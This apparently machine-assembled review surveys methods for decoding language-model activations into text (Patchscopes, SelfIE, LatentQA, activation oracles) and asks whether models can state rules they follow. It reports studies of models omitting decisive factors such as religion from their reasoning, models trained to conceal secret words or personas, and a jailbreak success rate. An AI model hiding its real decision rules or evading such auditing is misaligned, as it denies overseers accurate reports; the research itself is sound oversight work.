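# Decoding language-model activations into text: patched and trained decoders, and whether they recover rules the model cannot state

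## Activations, self-reports and decision rules a model cannot state

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Between input and output, it stores its working state as vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Since 2024, researchers have built tools that turn these vectors into sentences. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a prompt written to make a model explain it. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about such vectors. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe a vector in enough detail that the vector can be rebuilt from the description. The language model that writes the text is the decoder, and the model whose internal state it describes is the target model.

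A simpler way to find out what a model is doing is to ask it. A self-report is what a model says about itself in reply to an ordinary text question. Self-reports are very easy to collect and are sometimes right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can, in some circumstances, accurately answer questions about their own internal states, but warns that they may also make such claims up. Decoders are most useful where self-reports fall short. Identifying those cases requires knowing what a model represents internally and how far its self-reports can differ from that.

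### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model given the sentence "The boat reached the bank." first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence might become six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model converts each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. At this point, the vector for "bank" is the same as it would be in a sentence about money. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 64 layers.

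Each layer does two jobs. Its attention module moves information between positions, so that something of "boat" can reach the position of "bank". Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector and leave the old contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

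h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the vectors after attention has added its part but before the MLP has. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so this six-token sentence has 384 activations in a 64-layer model. Halfway through the layers, the activation at "bank" may well encode a riverside. Near the last layer, the activation at the same position has more to do with the next word.

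Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations. Two basic tools, probes and steering, depend on this correspondence. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read one property from activations. Given enough labelled examples of river banks and money banks, for instance, it finds a weighted sum of the activations that tells them apart. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs to change what it does. Barez and colleagues regard the correspondence between concepts and directions as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

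### Content and decision rules

An accurate probe shows that an activation encodes a property, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information can be left over from earlier processing and that later layers may never use it. An activation's content is everything it encodes, which is a great deal. A decision rule is much narrower. It is the input property or consideration that determines the model's output, so changing it changes the output.

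To test for this, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in only one respect to seven language models from 2025. In one pair, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation turned a rejection by Claude Sonnet 4 into an approval. The model never cited religion in its written reasoning, but described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

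One flipped pair proves little, since a model's answers vary anyway. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore counted the flips in each direction and tested whether the imbalance was larger than chance would produce. Over 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Religion was only one factor in the decision, and it changed the outcome in some marginal cases. Listing the content of the activations could not have singled it out, because they presumably also encode the applicant's name, income and many other details.

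Researchers can run a similar test inside the network. In amnesic probing they train a probe for a property, take the direction w that it has found, and subtract from the activation h whatever lies along that direction:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model then does worse at its task, the removed information was contributing to its performance. If performance doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have another copy of the information elsewhere.

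### Will not and cannot

The loan experiment detects an omission but does not explain it. Arcuschin and colleagues say the omission matters for oversight whether or not it is deliberate. For decoders, though, the reason for the omission matters a great deal. A model trained to deny that it knows a secret word will not state the word but could, and its activations probably represent the word in a form that another language model can put into English. A model that cannot state its rule may have no such representation of the rule. Barez and colleagues note recent doubts about whether every meaningful computation in a network can be described faithfully in natural language.

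To distinguish a rule that a model cannot state from one it merely does not state, researchers can ask the model directly, train it on examples of correct reports, and then test it on cases for which it has seen no report. This should improve its reports if it was only withholding the rule or lacked practice in stating it, so reports that stay wrong make it more likely that the model cannot state the rule.

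### The ArticulateRules study

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) ran almost the same test in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* Their dataset, ArticulateRules, contains 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input is a string of five words or numbers, labelled True or False. The model reads several dozen labelled examples and has to label one more. In a separate task, it reads the same kind of examples and has to state the rule, either by choosing between two options or in its own words.

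Many rules can fit the same examples, so the dataset also includes 15 kinds of altered input, including misspellings, synonyms, changes of case and an instruction to ignore the pattern. For example, a string containing "DOG" is needed to show whether a rule about "dog" is case-sensitive. A model that also labels these inputs correctly behaves much as if it followed the intended rule, so it is fair to expect it to state that rule.

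The scores below are percentages, averaged for each model over the three kinds of rule that it classified best.

| Model | Labels, ordinary inputs | Labels, altered inputs | Picks the rule from two options | States the rule freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (13B) | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

GPT-3 correctly applied the rules it handled best about 90% of the time, but correctly stated them only about 7% of the time. Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples) until it scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered inputs for ten kinds of rule. When asked to state those rules in its own words, it was wrong in all 200 cases. When given two options, it did better than chance on six of the ten kinds. For rules of the form "does not start with the word W", it picked the right option only 8%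 of the time.

The researchers then trained the model on correct explanations, always holding out the kind of rule they would test it on. Accuracy stayed at zero for seven of the ten kinds and reached 40% for the best. Using paraphrased explanations, worked reasoning or different training settings did not significantly improve it. For the rule that an input ends with "sharp", the model identified the right word but the wrong rule, writing that the input contains the word "sharp" and a noun.

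In an appendix, Sherburn and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning may only have added a linear classifier, similar to a probe, that maps the final activations to a label. The model would then classify inputs correctly, but the rule would exist only in the classifier's weights, which the parts of the model that produce text could not access. They did not test this hypothesis. If they are right, a decoder that reads the model's activations would find the features used in the decision (the word "sharp", its position) but no statement of the rule, because the activations would not contain one.

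The prompts in the fine-tuning experiment still held 32 labelled examples, and the researchers found that a person needs only 16 to work out any of the rules. An able reader could therefore have answered without knowing anything about the model. GPT-3's zero may partly reflect weakness at putting patterns into words, and GPT-4's 72% may come from reading the examples well, a possibility that Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot exclude. They also finished most of the work by June 2023, on models that have since been replaced.

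### Models of 2025 and 2026

Later experiments removed the examples from the prompt. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional agents, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each agent weighed five attributes using random weights that never appeared in the training text. In a fresh context, with no earlier choices to look back on, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. GPT-4o's reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at 0.54, compared with 0.10 for the same model before fine-tuning, so common sense does not explain the match. Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlation to 0.74 on the other half, which suggests that part of the shortfall came from lack of practice at reporting.

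Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed the same task through training in the Qwen3 family. After 1,000 steps, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its self-reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So for a good part of its training, the model followed a rule it could not state. Smaller Qwen3 models trained the same way learned to choose well but never to report.

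The preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network. When Atkinson and colleagues switched off the trained additions layer by layer, the later version of the model responded five to six layers earlier than the version that reported badly. They also trained pairs of models on single characters. Layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both the good and the bad reporters. It also mattered most for choosing in the good reporters, but in the bad reporters choosing peaked at layer 49. Qwen3-14B, which reported badly when they trained all 40 of its layers, did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing machinery for putting things into words to pick it up. This resembles the 2024 hypothesis and has much better evidence behind it, but all of that evidence comes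 from preferences made of five numbers, and the experiments do not show why the preferences move to earlier layers.

Rules with more structure seem harder for models to state. A forum post, *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, describes training two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, on tasks that included an invented board game in which a piece may capture only from certain squares. The models learned to play but made up false rules when asked to explain. In another task, which involved adding two numbers from a table, a model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training, so its correct answers may not have reflected what it learned. The failures may also partly reflect the training, which was narrow and, on chess, damaged the models' ability to say anything coherent about the game.

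### Where a decoded sentence comes from

The problem with the 32 examples in the prompt also arises whenever someone decodes an activation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels computed from its own activations, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of introspection. Simple classifiers given only the input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the models. The labels described the activations accurately, but the input text alone was enough to predict them. Privileged information means facts about the target model that its activations contain and its input text does not provide.

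A decoded sentence can draw on three sources: something the target model computed, the input text, and the decoder's own knowledge. For example, a decoder given an activation from the loan experiment might write, "The applicant belongs to a Hindu community and will be approved because this suggests good character." The affiliation is in the application, and the decoder may have recovered it from the activation. The approval may be a result that the target model had already computed. The "because" could also come from the target, or the decoder could have supplied it from general knowledge of how lenders think. The wording alone doesn't show which source each part came from.

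Whether a decoded sentence is true of the activation is therefore a separate question from whether it states the decision rule. For example, "The applicant is Hindu" could accurately describe the activation without giving an auditor any information about the rule.

Researchers interpret decoder output in three ways. Some think it reveals what the target model represents but does not express in its output. Others are more sceptical and think decoders mostly repeat the input text and fill the gaps from their own knowledge. A third group sees decoding as a new form of self-report, since the decoder is usually a copy of the target. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) directly examines whether a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can.

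## Patching activations into an inspection prompt

The earliest way of reading an activation as text reuses the last step of the model's own computation. After its final layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix W_U, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied the same step to activations from earlier layers and called it the logit lens:

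p = softmax(W_U h_ℓ)

If "Paris" is already the most probable token halfway through the layers, the model has probably computed its answer by then. As *U-Space* (2026) points out, skipping the remaining layers assumes that they change nothing. This is a poor assumption early in the network. The tuned lens, a later variant, first applies an affine mapping, f(h) = Ah + b. Researchers fit the matrix A and the vector b to bring the result as close as possible to the final-layer activation. Both lenses produce a ranked list of single tokens, which is little use for anything that takes a sentence to describe.

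### Moving a vector into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, replaced that single multiplication with a whole language model. They take an activation from one run of a model and insert it into a second run, over a placeholder in an inspection prompt, so that the continuation describes it. Four choices specify the activation: the source prompt S, the token position i, the target model M and the layer ℓ. Five more specify how to read it: the inspection prompt T, the placeholder's position i*, a mapping f, the decoder M* and the layer ℓ* at which the vector goes in. The procedure has four steps:

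1. Run M on S and save the activation h at position i and layer ℓ.
2. Apply f to it.
3. Run M* on T as far as layer ℓ*.
4. Overwrite the activation at position i* with f(h), then let M* finish its remaining layers and write on from there.

In symbols, the overwriting step is h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ)).

In the original run, later positions can attend to all of S, so information from any token could reach the output. After the move, information about S can reach the decoder only through the moved vector. But the decoder may write things the vector didn't contain, since Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. If the activation at "France" goes into "The capital of x is" and the decoder writes "Paris", the vector may have encoded only France.

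The inspection prompt determines what kind of information is sought from the vector. "The capital of x is" tests for one fact, while a list of names with short descriptions, ending in x, elicits a description. When the decoder is a copy of the target model, f can leave the vector unchanged. A different model stores concepts along different directions, and its vectors often have a different number of dimensions, so f has to be a learned mapping, usually affine. The insertion layer determines how many of the decoder's layers still process the vector. If the vector is inserted at the last layer, no processing remains, so the prompt has no effect and Patchscopes reduces to the logit lens.

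### Reading "Diana, Princess of Wales"

Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, and took the activation at the last token, "Wales". Their inspection prompt described Syria as a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor and Samsung as a South Korean electronics company, and ended with "x". They replaced the activation at "x" with the one from "Wales", at the same layer.

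The model generated "Country in the United Kingdom" from activations at layers 1 and 2. At layer 4 it described a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, and at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. At layer 6 it named Diana and added her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work. Attention apparently moved information about the earlier words of the name into the activation at "Wales" over several layers. The biographical details may have come from the decoder rather than the activation, since a vector that only identified Diana would be enough for the decoder to produce them.

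The same prompt fails for "Paris Hilton" at later layers. The model described a type of pasta at layer 1 (the last token is "ton", as in "rigatoni"), then the hotel company, and by layer 5 the socialite. From layer 7 onwards it wrote things like "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Overwriting x at layer 7 leaves the model's own activations for x at layers 1 to 6, and every new token it writes can still attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. It may also explain their results for 400 names, half well known and half obscure, where the descriptions grew more like Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly became less like them.

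### What Patchscopes recovered

The Patchscopes paper also compares its method with older tools. To predict a model's next token from a middle layer, it uses an inspection prompt of repeated tokens (such as "cat → cat"), which makes the decoder more likely to output the token the vector represents. In four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, from layer 10 upwards, this method matched the model's eventual top token more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens did. All three did badly in the first ten layers.

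To decode facts and common-sense properties, Patchscopes took the activation at the last token of a subject such as "United States" and inserted it in place of x in a prompt like "The largest city in x". On twelve tasks with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, it scored significantly higher than a probe on six and significantly lower on one, though half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples. It found a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, against 5.0% for the probe. A probe can choose only among answers in its training data, and few companies share a chief executive, so the right name was rarely available to it. The gap therefore reflects the advantage of an open vocabulary more than the amount of information in the activation.

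The best-known result is on two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. Ghandeharioun and colleagues selected 46 questions for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. The model answered 19.57% correctly when asked directly and 35.71% when told to think step by step. Moving the activation for "the company that created Visual Basic Script" to the end of "The current CEO of" raised accuracy to 50%. The comparison favors patching, because the step-by-step answers had to fit into 20 tokens and the researchers used their knowledge of how each question divides into steps. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

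They also used one model to describe another's activations. With an affine mapping between the two, Vicuna 13B generally described Vicuna 7B's activations better than Vicuna 7B did. In the Pythia family, the larger model gave worse descriptions than the smaller one. Mapping between families is harder. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) mapped activations from Llama 3.1 8B into Mistral's Ministral 8B, which scored between 0% and 14% on six fact-recall tasks. Given an activation from a sentence about the iPhone 4s, Ministral described a manufacturer of cash registers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have trained the mapping well enough.

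### SelfIE

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) developed a similar method at the same time. It has a chat model summarise a message, but puts the activation where the message would be. The user's turn contains five placeholders, which the method overwrites with the same vector at layer 3, and the assistant's turn begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Unlike the Diana prompt, this needs no worked examples, but it relies on the model's ability to follow instructions.

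SelfIE also has a way to flag text that the decoder has simply made up as it went along. A decoder might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" from a vector that encodes only the mountain. For each token t_i of the description, Chen and colleagues compute

relevancy = P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens, vector) − P(t_i | prompt, earlier tokens)

A word scores near zero if the decoder would have written it anyway, given the words before it. A high score shows that a word depends on the inserted vector, but not that the vector contained that word. For example, "Paris" would score highly even if the inserted vector represented only France.

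The main test of SelfIE used TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. Llama-2-70B-Chat read a passage of play, and the researchers took the activation at the last mention of an object, such as a wooden door. The inspection prompt then listed two possible states, open or closed. SelfIE was correct 60–80% of the time over 3,400 test cases, with better results from later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well, though random guessing would be right half the time. Smaller models did worse mainly because they did not follow the instruction. The 7B model failed to pick either option in 27.17% of cases, compared with 3.84% for the 70B model.

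Chen and colleagues also used SelfIE to choose edits to the model. They trained one layer until its activations for a question about making a Molotov cocktail no longer produced harmful descriptions. Before the edit, a jailbreak prompt drew harmful answers to 89.06% of 388 other requests. Afterward, it succeeded on 4.4%, and the model still correctly recalled 95.85% of a set of known facts. The descriptions were therefore accurate enough to guide a useful edit, although this does not confirm that any particular sentence in them is correct.

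### Why an untrained decoder misreads a vector

Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to process a vector inserted partway through its computation, and one reason patching can fail is a poor choice of layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues extracted facts best when both the source layer and the insertion layer were early or middle ones. They suggest that late activations have already shifted towards predicting the next token. Late insertion leaves traces of the placeholder and gives the information too few layers to reach the position where the decoder generates text. In SelfIE, inserting after about layer 20 reduced accuracy.

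Another problem is that late activations tend to be much larger than early ones, because each layer adds to the residual stream. If a large vector is inserted at an early layer, what the next layers add to it may have little effect, so some trained decoders rescale the vector. Results also depend on the wording of the inspection prompt and even on the computing set-up. When Li and colleagues ran their patches one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average score for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

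Even when an activation is inserted in a suitable place, the decoder can answer from its usual associations instead. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, gave models a source prompt describing a purple broccoli, took the activation at "broccoli", and inserted it into a question asking whether the colour of x is green or purple. The activation raised the score for "purple", but "green" still scored higher, so the decoder answered "green". Across four small models, faithfulness was 18.84% lower on average for objects with a strong usual colour than for objects without one.

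Their correction subtracts the habit. They ask the same question with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the vector, and combine the two sets of token scores:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with the vector − α × score with the plain word

Here α sets the strength of the correction. Gong and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 33%. The test was easy in one respect, because the prompt contained the right answer as one of two options, while an auditor looking for something unexpected has no options to choose from.

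### Counting a hit at any layer

When they scored extracted facts, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried inserting the activation at every layer of the decoder and counted an example as correct if the answer appeared in any of the resulting texts. For the two-step questions, they searched over every pair of source and insertion layers. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so this allowed up to 1,600 attempts per question, while each baseline had one.

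The chance of finding the right answer by luck grows quickly with repeated attempts. If each text has probability p of containing it by luck, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and one attempt at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that chance is about 28%.

Li and colleagues checked this with fictional people whose favourite sports, games and foods they had assigned at random. They trained a target model on these biographies, patched its activations into an ordinary Llama, and counted a hit if the right answer appeared at any of 32 layers. For comparison, they prompted an ordinary Llama 32 times without activations and counted a hit if any answer was right. Patching found the favourite board game 27% of the time and guessing found it 19% of the time. For sport the figures were 24% and 19%, and for food both were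 zero. Most of the apparent success therefore needed no activations. Guessing was also at a disadvantage, because its longer answers often ran past the 20-token limit.

Any-layer scoring also affects results on ordinary facts. On six fact-recall tasks, Patchscopes averaged 0.38 under this rule, still well below a model that read the input text. With a single source layer and a single insertion layer, the average was about 0.1. Part of that drop could come from a bad choice of layers. But someone using the method in practice does not know the answer in advance, so they would have 32 different texts and no way to tell which to believe. A fairer test picks the layer on one set of examples and reports the score on another.

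### Patching against trained decoders

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They took the activation at the last token of short texts, including news items, tweets and scientific passages, and asked each decoder one question about the gist and one about a detail. The trained decoders were an activation oracle and LatentQA, an earlier method of the same kind. Each method used the layer that worked best on validation data. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

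| Decoder | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |

On Llama, Patchscopes answered 98.9% of the questions and was almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues reran every method on their own data under one protocol, which may not have suited Patchscopes best. The task also measures only how much of the input text a decoder can recover. Even so, the gap is so wide that the protocol probably doesn't explain all of it, and it was no narrower on the larger model.

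Untrained patching is still used as a baseline and alongside other tools. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses SelfIE as its untrained baseline, inserting a vector into a question about a word's meaning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that combines Patchscopes with the logit lens and steering to read the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and so find out what fine-tuning changed.

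### Reading whole concepts without training a decoder

Newer work has returned to the lens and tried to get more than one token out of it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, drops the assumption that the remaining layers change nothing and estimates their average effect. It uses a matrix J_ℓ that records how small changes to an activation at layer ℓ alter the final-layer activations, averaged over many texts and positions:

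p = softmax(W_U N(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

N is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output step. The result is still a list of tokens, so an activation that encodes a black hole may yield only "black".

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends this to phrases with a method called Concept Lens. It takes high-ranking tokens from the lens and has the model complete each one, given the source text, so that "black" can become "black hole". It then places each candidate phrase in a fixed, neutral prompt, collects the activations that follow, and turns them into a vector for the phrase. Finally, it passes this vector and the original activation through the lens and ranks the candidates by how closely the two results match in direction. This ranking does not reward a phrase for merely sounding likely, which addresses the purple-broccoli problem.

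The test used 2,400 incomplete sentences, each of which requires an unstated intermediate concept to complete. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model should represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". Averaged over five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, Concept Lens ranked the intended concept in its top ten for 36.6% of sentences. Using the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that reads early layers better, raised this to 54.5%. An alternative with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts reached 21.7%.

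These scores also count a hit at any layer within a band of middle layers that the researchers fixed beforehand. This time the rule does little harm, because randomly ordered candidates reached the top ten in less than 0.1% of cases. Only the ranking is evidence about the activation, because the model is given the source text when it proposes phrases and could infer "black hole" from the clues. To test the ranking, Gong, Huang and Wang removed one concept's direction from the activation and added another's. The answer that fitted the new concept entered the model's top ten and the old answer dropped out in 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with less than 2% for random directions.

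Given an existing lens, calibrating Concept Lens for 52 layers of Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 hours on one A100 processor. By the paper's estimate, training a decoder of free-form phrases for a single layer would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours. However, Concept Lens only ranks phrases and doesn't write sentences. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to two puzzles, but Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly only for the puzzle that contradicted itself. Such a phrase suggests what the model detected, but doesn't show whether that information affected the answer.

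## Training a decoder to answer questions about activations

An untrained decoder misreads inserted vectors partly because nothing in its ordinary training resembles them. One remedy is to train it on examples that each contain an activation, a question about it and the right answer. Nobody can look up what an activation means, so researchers take activations from texts they already know something about and use that knowledge as the answer. The choice of texts largely determines what the decoder learns to say.

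### LatentQA and hidden instructions

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gave its name to the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in ordinary language. The paper's training method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, takes its training answers from instructions placed in the prompt. Each example has a control, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by a stimulus, such as "What color is the sky?", and a completion, such as "It be blue, matey". Because the researchers know the control, they know that the answer to "How will the assistant speak?" is "Like a pirate".

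OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of this data. It generated controls, expanded each into a short dialogue, and wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. Some questions ask for a description of the assistant, and others ask what follows from the control, such as how the assistant would respond to a stressed user. The dataset has 16,732 entries: 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 cases where the control gives the model information to use.

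If the decoder received the activations at "Imagine you are a pirate", it could recover the word "pirate" directly from them. Pan and colleagues therefore withhold those activations in part of the data and pass on only the ones from the stimulus, such as "What color is the sky?" That question has nothing to do with pirates, but attention has carried some information about the instruction forward to its tokens, and the decoder has to find it there. Other examples also include the completion's activations and are presumably easier, since a word like "matey" reveals the persona.

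The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. Training leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to them. The activations go in over placeholder tokens, the question follows as ordinary text, and training minimizes the cross-entropy of the answer:

L = − Σ_t log p(a_t | activations, question, a_1 … a_{t−1})

Here a_t is the answer's t-th token. The loss is low when the decoder gives a high probability to each token of the reference answer, whether or not the activations contain the information. If they don't, the decoder does best by giving the most likely answer, and it never learns to say that it can't tell. The completions came from o1-preview, which followed the controls better than the target model did. The answers therefore describe text that the target model read, which may differ from what it would have written.

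Pan and colleagues tried 25 combinations of source and insertion layers on Llama 3 8B. The decoder did best when they took activations from layer 15 and inserted them at layer 0, the first layer. Training lets the decoder adjust to the mismatch between the two layers.

On six kinds of factual question, such as the currency of a country, the trained decoder averaged 70% over the first 15 layers, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes. Averaging over layers avoids the problem of counting an answer as correct when it is right at only one layer. As with Patchscopes, the decoder may have supplied some of the facts itself.

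This was harder for the decoder in a test with hidden personas, where a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's messages) told the target model to pretend to be a famous person. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, which did not mention the persona. GPT-4 then used the decoder's answers to pick the persona from a list of 25. When all 25 were scientists, this method beat GPT-4 reading the full conversation by 18.7 percentage points and SelfIE by 77.3. Accuracy on the scientists rose with model size, from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 88% with 3 billion and 92% with 8 billion.

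The decoder can also steer the target model. Researchers choose a question and the answer they want, calculate how the activations would have to change to make that answer more likely, and train the target model in that direction. When Pan and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards being unbiased, the share of sentence pairs in which it gave the stereotyped version a higher probability fell from 64.3% to 60.9%. They argue that this would not be possible if the decoder's answers were mostly fabricated. The argument is reasonable for the concepts they steered, but it doesn't show that any particular answer is correct. Barez and colleagues list generalization among the method's open problems, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that three types of control may not be varied enough.

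### How activation oracles work

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to train a decoder that could handle questions quite unlike its training examples. Their inspection prompt names the layer, gives one placeholder for each activation, and ends with the question:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

LatentQA overwrites the activation at each placeholder. Activation oracles add to it instead, after the decoder's second layer:

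h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the decoder's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h.

For example, take h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 12). The length of h is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the length of v is 12. Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), and multiplying that by the length of h gives (0, 5). So h′ = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

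With v = (0, 1200), the result would also be (3, 9). Activations from late layers therefore can't overwhelm the oracle just because they are larger than those from early layers, and the same oracle can read vectors from different layers or the difference between two activations. But it cannot use any information the target model stores in the length of v.

Karvonen and colleagues switched from overwriting to adding because, when they trained with overwriting, the decoder's own activations at the placeholders grew 20-fold by the first layer's output and 100,000-fold by the second's. The choice of layer mattered less. Inserting after the first layer instead of the second lowered test scores by 1–11% on Llama 3.3 70B and made no clear difference to the training loss on two smaller models.

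The training data has three parts:

| Type of data | Examples | Typical task | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the tokens just before or after these activations | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Is this sentiment positive?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The LatentQA data |

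Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. Half of the examples come from web pages and half from chat logs. But this training also teaches the oracle text inversion, which is recovering the input text from activations and answering from that text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, since the oracle may only be paraphrasing nearby text. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit the problem by providing only a single activation, from near the end of the text, in two-thirds of the classification examples. An oracle that receives the whole sequence can often reconstruct the text and classify that instead.

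The three parts total 1 million examples, or about 65 million tokens. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours of H200 time for Llama 3.3 70B. Training required no stored activations, because switching off the LoRA adapter turns the oracle back into the target model, which can produce them as needed.

The recipe needs some adjustment for newer model designs. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) applied it to Qwen3.6-27B, which uses a different mechanism to move information between tokens in three-quarters of its layers. The original settings did not attach the adapter to that mechanism, and the training loss stayed too high until the researchers extended the adapter to it. Training then took about 36 hours on one B200 GPU. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites an August 2026 report by Choi and colleagues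 at the research group Transluce on oracles for trillion-parameter models.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an ordinary chat model, then used it without further training on versions of that model that they or others had fine-tuned. The oracles recovered some secret words and fictional biographical facts that appeared nowhere in the prompt. This method requires a clean earlier version of the model, which an auditor may not have. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues found that oracles do significantly worse without a clean version. They tested a worst case, in which the model's planted quirks were fully expressed, and did not settle whether an oracle trained on an early checkpoint could audit a later one.

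### Variety and quantity of data

To find out what the extra data contributed, Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on system-prompt questions alone, then added classification, then context prediction. They compared these with an untrained model on twelve combinations of target model and test. The oracle trained on all three kinds of data scored best on ten and was within the margin of error of the best on the other two. But each addition also made the training set bigger, so the comparison doesn't show whether the variety or the quantity of data raised the scores.

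Training three oracles on Qwen3-8B separated the effects of data variety and quantity, at least partly. The first was trained on 400,000 examples of system-prompt questions and classification. The second was trained on the same number of examples, but 60% were context prediction, leaving only 160,000 ordinary questions with answers. It still did better on most tests, so the more varied mixture was better at the same size. The third was trained on the full million examples and did better still, so quantity helped too.

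The experiment covers one model and one added type of data, so context prediction may have helped because it is useful training in itself rather than because it made the mixture more varied. Karvonen and colleagues also tried training oracles to explain features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features. They left this data out because the results were mixed.

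The full mixture also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. On one secret-keeping test, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the second best, while the full mixture gave stable results across almost the whole range of learning rates. Oracles trained on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model could also classify activations from 33% and 66%, depths they were not trained on, but did much worse in the first tenth of the layers.

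### Predictive concept decoders

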